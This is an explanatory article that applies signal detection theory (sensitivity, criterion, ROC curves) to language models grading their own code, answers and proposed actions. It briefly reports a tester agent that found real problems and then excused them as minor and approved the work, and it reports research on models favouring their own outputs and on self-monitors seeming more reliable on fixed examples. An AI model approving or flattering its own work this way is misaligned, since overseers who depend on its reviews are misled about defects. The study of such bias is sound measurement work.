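# Sensitivity and Response Bias When Language Models Grade Their Own Outputs

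## Why a high approval rate does not show good judgment

In self-grading, a language model judges the correctness, quality or safety of its own output, such as a piece of code, an exam answer, or an action that a software agent is about to take. The verdict is often yes or no, and the share of outputs that the model approves is weak evidence of how well it judges. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering in the 1950s, replaces this share with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before it approves an output.

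Suppose a coding model writes 100 patches (small changes to a program), reviews each one and approves 92. An engineer then tests all 100 thoroughly. If 90 are correct, the model might have approved 89 of those and 3 of the 10 faulty ones. If only 50 are correct, it might have approved 46 of the correct patches and 46 of the faulty ones. The approval rate is 92% in both cases. In the first, the model reviewed well and most of the code was good. In the second, it approved faulty patches as often as correct ones, so its approval gave no information about whether a patch was correct.

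Counting how often the verdicts agree with the tests helps here (96 times against 50), but it fails in other cases. If 90 of 100 patches are correct, a reviewer that approves every patch without reading it agrees with the tests 90 times. A reviewer that catches all ten faulty patches but also rejects 15 good ones agrees only 85 times.

### Where models grade their own work

Self-grading is already common in software teams. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. More important here, 24% said their organisations track no code review metrics, and only 22% said they track defects that reach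 production. A team that does not track defects has little besides the approvals themselves to judge the reviews by.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs an automated review on its own changes and revises them before it opens a pull request (a formal proposal to merge a change). Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks at them. Changes also go through tests, a separate security review and, for riskier changes, human approval, so a mistaken approval by Claude won't necessarily reach users.

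OpenAI has published a real counterpart to the 92 approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the company's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote entirely in the cloud. The 64% without comments may be clean, or the reviewer may have missed their faults, and the percentage doesn't show which. A change in such a figure is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an automated reviewer. Either better detection or a greater readiness to comment would produce such a rise.

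Developers also use models to filter their own samples, drawing many candidate answers from a model and keeping those it approves. Claude Code's review system includes a step like this. Several agents search a code change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each reported bug, and the engineer sees only the reports that pass the vote. The outputs being judged are the bug reports, and a report is correct if the bug is real.

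Self-grading is less visible in benchmark scoring. Open-ended questions have no simple answer key, so researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers. If that model is also being tested, it grades some of its own answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) includes safety benchmarks among its examples of models acting as evaluators, along with assistants that decide whether their own proposed actions are safe to carry out. When such an assistant approves an action, the action goes ahead immediately.

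### Four outcomes and a threshold

An output is correct or incorrect, and the judge approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The hypothetical patches fall into them as follows.

| Outcome | Mostly good code, good reviewer | Half the code faulty, indiscriminate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit (correct, approved) | 89 | 46 |
| Miss (correct, rejected) | 1 | 4 |
| False alarm (incorrect, approved) | 3 | 46 |
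| Correct rejection (incorrect, rejected) | 7 | 4 |
| All approvals | 92 | 92 |

The approval rate adds hits to false alarms, which hides how many of each there were. Signal detection theory separates them into the hit rate, the share of correct outputs that the judge approves, and the false-alarm rate, the share of incorrect outputs that the judge approves. These are about 99% and 30% for the good reviewer, and both are 92% for the indiscriminate one. Software engineers usually apply the same terms to bugs, so that a "miss" is a bug nobody caught and a "false alarm" is a spurious complaint. Here the signal is correctness, so an uncaught bug is a false alarm.

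*Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, uses the example of a walk on a foggy night to explain why even a judge with some skill makes both kinds of mistake. The observer must decide whether someone is coming down the street. They combine a sound like footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. The number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, so an empty street sometimes yields more evidence than an occupied one. The observer chooses a cut-off and answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds it, but no cut-off separates the two situations perfectly.

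The same description applies to a model reviewing a patch. Its evidence consists of signs that the code works, such as the presence of a function, handlers for edge cases, and test output that looks right. Correct patches show more of these signs on average, though some look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence distributions for correct and faulty patches, relative to their spread. The criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before approving a patch. Lowering it leads the judge to approve more correct patches and more faulty ones. Only greater sensitivity lets a judge approve more correct patches without also approving more faulty ones. This description doesn't require a literal threshold inside the network. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the mapping from human observers to language models as "functional,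 not literal", a way of breaking down performance.

A low criterion can be reasonable. Landy shows that the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and how much harm each kind of error does. Someone expecting a friend can reasonably take the slightest hint as an arrival. Similarly, a model whose code is right nine times in ten has some reason to approve on modest evidence. But a faulty change to a payment system does more harm than a typo in a research notebook, so payment code calls for a stricter reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explicitly accepted that their deployed reviewer would catch somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer spurious comments, whereas for the automated checks they use in training they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible. The approval rate therefore partly reflects a policy about which errors to tolerate, as well as the quality of the code and the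 skill of the judge.

Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the terms hit, miss and false alarm to the Second World War, when someone had to decide, for example, whether to drop a depth charge on a possible submarine. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors in the early 1950s. Their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner took the ideas into psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Researchers there had long measured sensitivity by hits, with rough corrections for false alarms. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the new approach to people watching for a light against a uniformly lit background. They derived the form the data should take and reported experiments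 that agreed with it. Green and Swets (1966) then set out the theory at book length in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The theory replaced the fixed sensory threshold of the older view with a criterion that the observer controls. Ashby and Wenger report that thousands of applications have since confirmed that a stronger signal mostly changes sensitivity, while different rewards and penalties mostly change the criterion.

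### Two hypotheses about self-grading

One hypothesis is that a model grading its own work can tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. On this view, its evidence of correctness tends to be stronger for the correct outputs, and when it approves nearly everything, the main reason is that most of the outputs are correct (a high base rate). The rival hypothesis is that self-grading mainly biases the model toward approval, so that it accepts its own work, good or bad, on weaker evidence than it would require for anyone else's.

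The hypotheses predict different patterns in the four outcomes. Under a pure shift, hits and false alarms rise together and the separation between good and bad outputs stays as it was. If the model discriminates, its hit rate stays well above its false-alarm rate wherever the cut happens to be. (A uniform boost to the evidence for every output would produce the same verdicts as a lower cut, so counts of verdicts cannot distinguish those two mechanisms.)

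Both hypotheses can be partly true. A model may tell its good patches from its bad ones far better than chance and still approve too many bad ones. Self-grading may also raise the scores of wrong outputs more than those of right ones, as Khullar and colleagues found for code. In that case, the model becomes worse at telling the two apart as well as more likely to approve.

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described a setup in which one Claude agent built applications and another tested them, so the judge shared a model with the author but had not written the work itself. In early runs, the tester would identify real problems, then explain them away as minor and approve the work. This looks like a lenient criterion, but confirming that would require knowing how readily the tester excused apparent problems in sound work, which the account doesn't report. The tester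 also missed subtler bugs because it tested superficially. This is a failure of sensitivity, since evidence that the tester never gathered cannot affect its verdict. The distinction matters in practice because stricter instructions can raise the threshold for approval but cannot supply the missing evidence.

### The judge wrote the items

In a classic detection experiment, the experimenter chooses the stimuli that the observer judges, but Cacioli points out that a language model generates the response it then evaluates. This complicates attempts to move the criterion, because changing a model's sampling settings may also change the answer it judges, whereas making a listener more cautious does not change the tone they hear.

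A model tends to write what it assigns a high probability, so its wrong answers are mostly ones it already rated as likely, not a random sample of all wrong answers. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may well approve Sydney on review, although it would reject Lima. A judge tested on errors like Lima will therefore show high sensitivity, but it will probably show lower sensitivity on its own errors. Cacioli planned to check whether the models' habits of generation had distorted the comparison by replacing each model's own wrong answers with randomly sampled wrong ones. The same problem can occur in code, when a model misreads the specification and writes a bug, and the same misreading later makes the bug look like the intended behaviour.

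A model may still be able to detect its own errors. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed one usually takes only a few targeted checks. A reviewer that can run the code also gets evidence the model did not have when it wrote the change. Grading its own output can mean that a model grades an answer in the same response, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a fresh context with no record of having written it. Claude Code's first automated review uses a fresh context.

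Selection also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because each model grades a different set of outputs. If a strong model leaves a few subtle errors and a weak one leaves dozens of crude ones, the weak model could score better at self-grading simply because its mistakes are easier to see. Comparisons between human-written and model-written code have the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered known bugs more often in human-written code than in Codex's, and suggested that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify, but a blind spot for the model's own errors would produce the same result.

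Researchers can give every judge the same fixed set of outputs, but then most judges are not grading their own work. Khullar and colleagues warn that fixed examples can make a monitor appear more reliable than it will be on its own actions. Researchers can instead keep the output constant and change who appears to have written it, but a model may not treat text inserted under its name as its own. They can also keep the judge constant and change the real author, but then the difficulty of the errors may change too.

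## Calculating sensitivity and criterion from verdicts

All of these designs yield a verdict on each output and a label recording whether the output was correct. Counting these gives the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Calculating sensitivity and criterion from H and F requires an assumption about the evidence behind the verdicts, then two lines of algebra.

### From two rates to d' and c

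In the standard model, the strength of an output's evidence, x, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among incorrect outputs and another with the same spread but a higher mean among correct outputs. Nobody observes x directly, so we can choose a scale on which each distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and zero is halfway between the two means. If d' is the distance between the means, the incorrect outputs have a mean of −d'/2 and the correct ones have a mean of +d'/2. The criterion c is the judge's cut-off on this scale. A judge with c = 0 makes both kinds of error at the same rate, one with a negative c is lenient, and one with a positive c is strict.

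The calculation also uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the area under that curve lies to the left of 0, so z(.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheet programs include this function.

Now consider the correct outputs. Their mean lies d'/2 − c above the criterion, and H is the share of their curve that exceeds the criterion, so z(H) = d'/2 − c. The mean of the incorrect outputs lies −d'/2 − c above it (usually a negative number), so z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

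d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the formulas with an observer whose hit rate is .9332 and whose false-alarm rate is .3085. The z-scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. The means of the signal and noise distributions are therefore two standard deviations apart, and the observer says yes to anything above a point half a standard deviation below their midpoint.

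The sign convention for c varies between papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that judge recommendations, treats a flawed recommendation as the signal and rejection as the positive response, so a negative c there means the judge is biased toward rejecting. Swapping the roles replaces H with 1 − F and F with 1 − H. Since z(1 − F) = −z(F), d' stays the same and c changes sign. Some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c. Others report β, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the criterion, which relates to c by ln β = c × d'. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c because c, unlike β, does not change with sensitivity.

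The calculation assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. A single pair of rates cannot test either assumption, because any H and F strictly between 0 and 1 fit some d' and c exactly. If the spreads differ, a change in the judge's leniency alone also changes d'. Detecting this requires graded ratings or several operating points.

### A neutral prompt and a lenient one

In this invented example, a model reviews 200 of its own outputs, 100 correct and 100 incorrect. It reviews them once with a neutral prompt and once with an instruction to approve anything reasonable.

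| | Neutral prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved, of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Incorrect outputs approved, of 100 | 44 | 74 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| d' | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| c | −0.35 | −1.14 |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are correct | .680 | .605 |
| Accuracy if 90% of outputs are correct | .776 | .881 |

The lenient prompt raises approvals from 124 to 169. Sensitivity stays at about 1, while the criterion falls by 0.8 of a standard deviation. People respond to instructions in much the same way. In the detection experiment in *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants had an average c of 0.73 when told to avoid false alarms and −0.13 when told to catch as many targets as possible, while their d' was similar in both conditions. The shift in c ranged from 0.23 to 1.54 across participants.

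Accuracy is a poor measure of sensitivity here. At a base rate of 50% the lenient prompt looks worse (.605 against .680), and at 90% it looks much better (.881 against .776), although the judge separates good outputs from bad ones equally well in all four cases. At the 90% base rate, approving everything unread would again score .90, which beats both prompts. Machine-learning papers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and on incorrect outputs, but this doesn't solve the problem. It equals the accuracy in the 50% row of the table whatever the base rate, so the lenient prompt still scores lower. Two models can also have nearly equal balanced accuracy but opposite criteria. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied models deciding whether to act, a different yes/no decision from self-grading. On one benchmark of tool use, two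 models had balanced accuracies of .65 and .64. One rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

### When leniency is the best policy

A criterion of −1.14 is too lenient if it is lower than the best criterion, which the same model gives for any base rate and any pair of weights on the two kinds of error.

Take equal costs first, so that the aim is simply to make as few errors as possible. The judge should then approve an output whenever it is more likely correct than not, given its evidence. Before the judge looks at anything, the odds that an output is correct are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Evidence of strength x multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two curves' heights at x, which for equal-spread bell curves is e raised to the power d'x. The best criterion, c*, is the point where the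 resulting odds are exactly even:

[p/(1 − p)] × e^(d'c*) = 1, and therefore c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

When half the outputs are correct, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is the midpoint, so both prompts in the example are too lenient. With p = .9 and d' = 1, c* is about −2.2, and both prompts are too strict. The ideal judge then approves more than 99% of the correct outputs and about 95% of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is .901, barely above the .90 for approving everything. Approving nearly everything is still the best use of weak evidence when most of the outputs are correct. Higher sensitivity moves c* back towards the midpoint. With d' = 2 and the same base rate, c* is about −1.1, the ideal judge approves about 54% of incorrect outputs, and accuracy rises to .93.

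To show that a model is too lenient toward its own work, a researcher therefore has to compare its c with the c* for that model's sensitivity and base rate, or with its c on comparable work by someone else. Comparing it with zero isn't enough. The base rate used for c* must be the one the judge will face in use. A test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs is good for estimating H and F, but the best criterion for that test set may be far too strict for judging a coding agent that is usually right.

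Hardly anyone deploys a reviewer in order to approve 95% of the faulty patches, of course, and the reason is that the costs are seldom equal. Let C_F be the cost of approving an incorrect output and C_M the cost of rejecting a correct one. The judge should now approve only when the odds of correctness exceed C_F/C_M, which adds one term to the formula:

c* = {ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(C_F/C_M)} / d'

At a base rate of .9 and d' = 1, the effect of the base rate is exactly canceled if approving a faulty patch does 9 times the harm of rejecting a correct one. The best criterion, c*, is then 0, and the ideal judge approves 69% of correct patches and 31% of faulty ones. If approving a faulty patch does 20 times the harm, c* rises to about 0.8, and the judge approves only 38% of correct patches and 10% of faulty ones. Only better evidence would let the judge approve more correct patches without also approving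 more faulty ones.

In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) give the general version of this formula, with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes, and note that base rates and payoffs have additive effects on the best criterion. They also report that people commonly move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In one experiment they reanalysed, listeners told a high tone from a low one, and a correct "high" paid four times as much. The best criterion was about −0.4. Listeners without significant symptoms of low mood or anxiety averaged −0.13, and those with them averaged 0.05. A language model may not adjust any better, particularly since it may have no information about its own error rate or about what happens to the output after approval.

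Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, argue that a strategy is optimal only for a stated outcome. The two-prompt example supports this. At a 90% base rate, the lenient prompt makes fewer errors, but 92.0% of the outputs it approves are correct, against 94.2% under the neutral prompt. A developer who can easily draw more samples and cares only about the quality of the approved outputs would choose the neutral prompt and accept its lower overall accuracy.

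### Rates of 0 or 1, and too few mistakes

On a small test set, a lenient judge will often approve every correct output. H is then 1 and z(1) is infinite, so the formulas give no finite value for sensitivity or criterion. The same happens if the judge approves every incorrect output, or none.

Two corrections for rates of 0 or 1 are common. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), so H becomes (hits + 0.5)/(correct outputs + 1), and F changes in the same way. Its advocates apply it to all data, whether or not a rate is extreme. In the neutral-prompt example, it lowers d' only from 0.99 to 0.98. The 1/(2N) rule changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs behind the rate.

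Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulating observers whose true sensitivity he knew, with 10,000 runs for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always erred by underestimating d', while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Both did worse as observers became more lax, as a judge inclined to approve would be. For an observer with a true d' of 1 who said yes to 95% of noise trials, 100 trials and the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56. Such an observer's true hit rate is about .996, so most runs of that length contain no misses, and the correction caps z(H).

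In self-grading, the groups of correct and incorrect outputs are often very unequal in size, which can distort d' after correction. Suppose a model writes 90 correct outputs and 10 incorrect ones and approves all 100. It has shown no ability to tell them apart, but the log-linear rule turns its rates into 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, or .995 and .955, giving a d' of 0.85. The 1/(2N) rule gives 0.89. This apparent sensitivity comes entirely from the group sizes, because both rules lower the rate more for the smaller group. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers take d' to be 0 when both rates are 1, which is more sensible here. If a paper reports a respectable d' for a judge that rejects almost nothing, the result needs checking against the raw counts.

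Even when neither rate is extreme, a small sample of incorrect outputs gives an imprecise estimate of F. Suppose the lenient judge's hit rate is exactly .95, and it approves 74 of 100 incorrect outputs. A 95% confidence interval for F (by Wilson's method) runs from about .65 to .82, which puts d' between 0.7 and 1.3. If it approves 7 of 10 instead, the interval runs from about .40 to .89, which puts d' between 0.4 and 1.9. Adding more correct outputs does not narrow that range. A model that is better at its task makes fewer errors, so it is harder to measure how well it catches them.

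Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same formulas, with the log-linear correction, to models refusing safe and unsafe requests. They tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests, but three frontier models on only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Simulations by Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, show that the number of trials, the difficulty of the task and the corrections themselves can all distort d'.

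Pooling verdicts from several prompts or kinds of task gives larger counts, but the pooled estimates are reliable only if the judge's sensitivity and criterion are similar across those prompts or tasks. In the example, pooling the neutral and lenient verdicts gives H = .875, F = .59 and d' = 0.92, which is lower than the d' for either prompt alone.

### What a change in c can't reveal

A fall in c does not necessarily mean that the judge requires less evidence, since a uniform boost to the evidence changes the verdicts in the same way. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrate this with simulated observers judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm) under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter.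 The observers always answered "long" when the line looked longer than 6 cm. The illusion changed only the apparent lengths, yet it shifted c and not d'. When Witt and colleagues reran the simulation with accurate perception and a shifting rule, they got similar values of d' and c.

Suppose a judge approves an output whenever the evidence for it exceeds a fixed level k, and some manipulation adds b to the evidence for every output, good or bad. The measured criterion is c = k − b. Verdicts determine only this difference, so lowering k by 0.8 changes them in the same way as raising b by 0.8. In the two-prompt example, the lenient prompt may have relaxed the model's standard, or it may have made all 200 outputs look better. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* likewise concludes that, in human vision, the two explanations are equally valid without a direct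 measure of the observer's internal state. A language model's internal states are easier to examine than a person's, but researchers would still have to establish which internal quantity is the evidence.

If a model approves more of its own outputs than of equally good outputs by others, with d' unchanged, the verdicts can't show whether it applies a more lenient criterion to its own outputs or rates them higher before applying the criterion. They do show that the model favours its own outputs, that it approves more faulty ones as a result, and that the extra approvals don't come from better discrimination. A stricter threshold offsets a uniform increase in the ratings just as well as it offsets a more lenient criterion, so someone who only wants fewer false approvals may not need to know the cause.

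Witt and colleagues make an exception for manipulations that shift only one of the two distributions. A perceptual effect then appears in d', and they argue that c reflects only the decision rule. The formulas don't quite support the claim about c. Suppose that seeing its own name on a patch raises a model's evidence of correctness by 0.5 for incorrect patches but not for correct ones, and that its decision rule doesn't change. If d' was 1, it drops to 0.5, as they say. But the midpoint between the distributions rises by 0.25, so c, which is measured from the midpoint, falls by 0.25. Lower sensitivity and greater leniency in the same study may therefore come from a single effect on the evidence.

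The moving midpoint also makes c hard to compare across test sets. If one benchmark's wrong answers are more plausible than another's, the same judge with the same rule will have a lower c on it. Dong and colleagues raise this objection to criteria estimated from ordinary right/wrong labels, and they avoid the problem by computing the evidence themselves. They ask models whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and use a formula to score how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. Zero on that scale means the same for every model. Nobody has an equivalent scale for the correctness of a patch or an essay, so comparisons of c are safest when the judges grade the same outputs.

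Dong and colleagues also isolated bias caused by a preference for a particular answer word. They asked each question again in reversed form, for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" now meant "act". A model that prefers the word "no" looks reluctant to act under the original wording and eager to act under the reversed one, whereas a model with a high threshold for acting looks reluctant under both. Averaging the criteria from the two wordings cancels the word preference. Of the 16 models tested, four had seemed cautious almost entirely because they preferred "no", and the other twelve stayed cautious after the correction. The same check would be easy to run on a self-grading model by asking of each output both whether it is correct and whether it contains an error.

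### Errors in the correctness labels

H and F are only as accurate as the labels that mark outputs correct or incorrect. Unit tests can miss a bug or fail a correct patch over a formatting detail, and answer keys can omit valid answers.

Suppose first that the labelling errors are unrelated to the judge's verdicts. Each group then contains some outputs that belong in the other, which moves the two rates closer together and shrinks d'. How much d' shrinks depends heavily on the base rate. For example, suppose the neutral-prompt judge, with H = .80 and F = .44, grades 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. If the tests wrongly fail 10% of the correct outputs, 90 good outputs join the 100 bad ones. The judge approves 72 of those 90 and 44 of the 100, so the measured F is 116/190, or .61, although 72 of these 116 apparent false alarms are correct approvals. Measured d' falls from 0.99 to 0.56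 and c from −0.35 to −0.56, so the judge appears less sensitive and more lenient than it is.

At a 50% base rate, the same 10% error rate would lower d' only to 0.91. The opposite mistake, passing 10% of the incorrect outputs, lowers d' only to 0.98 at a 90% base rate, because it adds just 10 incorrect outputs to 900 correct ones. Overly strict labels are therefore the main danger for a model that is usually right. They can also be common. When Cacioli spot-checked an automatic scorer, it had marked 30.1% of correct answers wrong but only 1.3% of wrong answers right.

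Labelling errors that tend to agree with the judge's verdicts are worse, since they can make a poor judge look good. In the example with 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the tests might pass 10 of the 44 faulty outputs that the neutral judge approved, perhaps because the same model wrote the tests and misread the specification in the same way. Those 10 false alarms would then count as hits. H would rise to 90/110 and F would fall to 34/90, which would raise d' from 0.99 to 1.22 and move c slightly towards strictness. Using a second language model to supply the labels carries the same risk if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

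Comparisons between judges on the same outputs can be more robust to label errors than the absolute values of sensitivity and criterion. Dong and colleagues deliberately corrupted the annotations behind their labels until a quarter of the answers changed. The models kept their rankings on both measures, but their criteria shifted towards acting. This is reassuring for a claim that one model is more lenient than another, but less so for a claim that a model is lenient at all.

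If outputs are constructed with known contents, the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates don't depend on a second grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 short answers constructed this way, each scored against a ten-item checklist, with the presence or absence of every item fixed when the answer was made. However, as with any fixed set of outputs, the judge is not grading its own work.

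## ROC curves and what they add to a single pair of rates

Researchers need several pairs of rates from the same judge to test the equal-spread normal model, which predicts how H must rise as F rises. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. Researchers can collect the pairs by running the judge again under stricter and looser instructions, but asking once for a graded score requires fewer runs.

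### From ratings to a curve

Suppose the model in the two-prompt example rates its 200 outputs on a four-step scale instead of approving or rejecting them.

| Rating | Correct outputs, of 100 | Incorrect outputs, of 100 | H if this rating or higher counts as approval | F on the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, surely correct | 50 | 16 | .50 | .16 |
| 3, probably correct | 30 | 28 | .80 | .44 |
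| 2, probably wrong | 15 | 30 | .95 | .74 |
| 1, surely wrong | 5 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns add up the counts from the top. If only a 4 counts as approval, the judge approves 50 correct outputs and 16 incorrect ones. If a 3 also counts, it approves 80 and 44, which is the neutral prompt's operating point. If a 2 counts as well, it approves 95 and 74, which is the lenient prompt's operating point. The strict cut, where only a 4 counts, is new. It has the same d' as the others, 0.99, and a criterion of +0.50.

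The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the judge approves nothing. It climbs steeply to (.16, .50), then less steeply through (.44, .80) and (.74, .95), and ends in the top right corner, where the judge approves everything. The curve for a judge with no sensitivity would follow the diagonal, where H equals F, and the curve for a perfect judge would pass through the top left corner.

A verdict plus a confidence rating works as well. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, merges the two into one scale that runs from confident answers of one kind, through unsure answers of both kinds, to confident answers of the other. Cacioli describes each confidence level as a virtual criterion. This assumes that a cut-off applied to the ratings afterwards behaves like an instruction given beforehand, but in people the match is imperfect. Kornbrot notes that measured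 sensitivity usually stays constant when experimenters change the bias between conditions, but varies somewhat across the cut-offs within one set of ratings.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarises sensitivity across all the cuts. Joining the points with straight lines leaves four strips underneath, with areas of .0400, .1820, .2625 and .2535, which add up to .738. AUROC is also the chance that a random correct output is rated above a random incorrect one, counting each tie as half. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, the correct output has the higher rating in 6,270 and the ratings tie in 2,220, which gives 7,380 out of 10,000, or .738 again.

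The normal model gives a slightly larger area. The difference in evidence between a random correct output and a random incorrect one has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. For d' = 1, the area is .760. The trapezoid area is smaller because the straight lines between points run beneath the bulging curve. A finer scale would add points and close most of the gap, so two studies of the same judge can report different AUROCs just because one used a coarser scale.

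### What the area leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge added 30 points to every confidence score, its AUROC would not change, although it would approve far more outputs at any fixed cut-off. The neutral and lenient prompts lie on the same curve, so they share an AUROC even though their criteria differ by 0.8. A high AUROC for self-grading is evidence that the model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, but it does not show whether the model approves too many. Determining that requires the judge's actual operating point. The operating point alone is not enough to compare judges, however. As *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out, comparing two judges at their default settings compares two arbitrary points on two different curves.

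Statistical software will also compute an AUROC from plain yes/no verdicts, but this version depends on the criterion. With one operating point, the curve is two straight lines, and the area beneath them is (H + 1 − F)/2. This is balanced accuracy, which is lower for the lenient prompt.

The gap between the two versions of AUROC can be large. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open-weight models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the AUROC was .582 when computed from the yes/no verdicts and .873 when computed from the probability that the model assigned to "yes" at the moment of the verdict. The probabilities ranked the solutions rather well, but the verdicts discarded most of that ranking, so the first figure alone would suggest that the model could hardly recognise its own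 errors. Under the equal-spread normal model, a judge with an AUROC of .873 could reach a balanced accuracy of about .79 with a well-placed cut (a calculation that Gulati and Wunder do not make), so Qwen's actual cut was probably far from the midpoint.

AUROC can also hide differences at the cutoff a developer cares about. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC reflects the proportion of errors caught, averaged over every share of outputs a team could review, from 0% to 100%. A team that can check only 5% of answers has no use for most of that range. On the same problems, Gulati and Wunder compared Qwen's "yes" probability with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The AUROCs were too close to separate (.873 and .858), but the 5% of answers that the classifier scored lowest contained 40% of the errors, while the 5% with the lowest "yes" probability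 contained 31%.

### When the two kinds of output differ in spread

With several points, we can test the equal-spread assumption. In the standard model, z(H) = d' + z(F), so a plot of z(H) against z(F), called a z-ROC, should be a straight line with a slope of 1 that crosses the vertical axis at d'. The three invented points, at (−0.99, 0), (−0.15, 0.84) and (0.64, 1.64), fit this pattern.

Now let the evidence for incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for correct outputs a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. For a cut-off k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Replacing −k in the second equation with z(F) gives

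z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

The line is still straight, but its slope, s, is now 1/σ, the spread for incorrect outputs divided by the spread for correct ones. A slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more among correct outputs. There is no longer a single standard deviation in which to express the distance between the means, so the usual index, d_a, divides it by the root mean square of the two. In terms of the line this is

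d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z-intercept)

The z-intercept is the value of z(H) where z(F) is zero, and it can be calculated from any point on the line as z(H) − s × z(F). If s is 1, d_a equals d'. Under the normal model, the AUROC is Φ(d_a/√2) for any slope s, so d_a is the d' that an equal-spread judge would need to have the same AUROC. The formula printed in Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* multiplies z(H) by s instead of multiplying z(F) by s, which gives wrong values unless s is 1. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the intercept form, which avoids this error.

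When the evidence distributions for correct and incorrect outputs have unequal spread, someone who has only a judge's verdicts can mistake a shift in its criterion for a change in sensitivity. Take a judge whose z-ROC has a slope of .6 and an intercept of 1. When it approves half of the incorrect outputs, z(F) is 0 and z(H) is 1, so H is .84 and the equal-variance d' is 1.0. If it relaxes its criterion until it approves 84% of the incorrect outputs, z(F) is about 1, z(H) is 1.6 and H is about .945, so d' is 0.6. d' has fallen by 40%, even though the two distributions haven't moved and d_a is 1.21 at both points.

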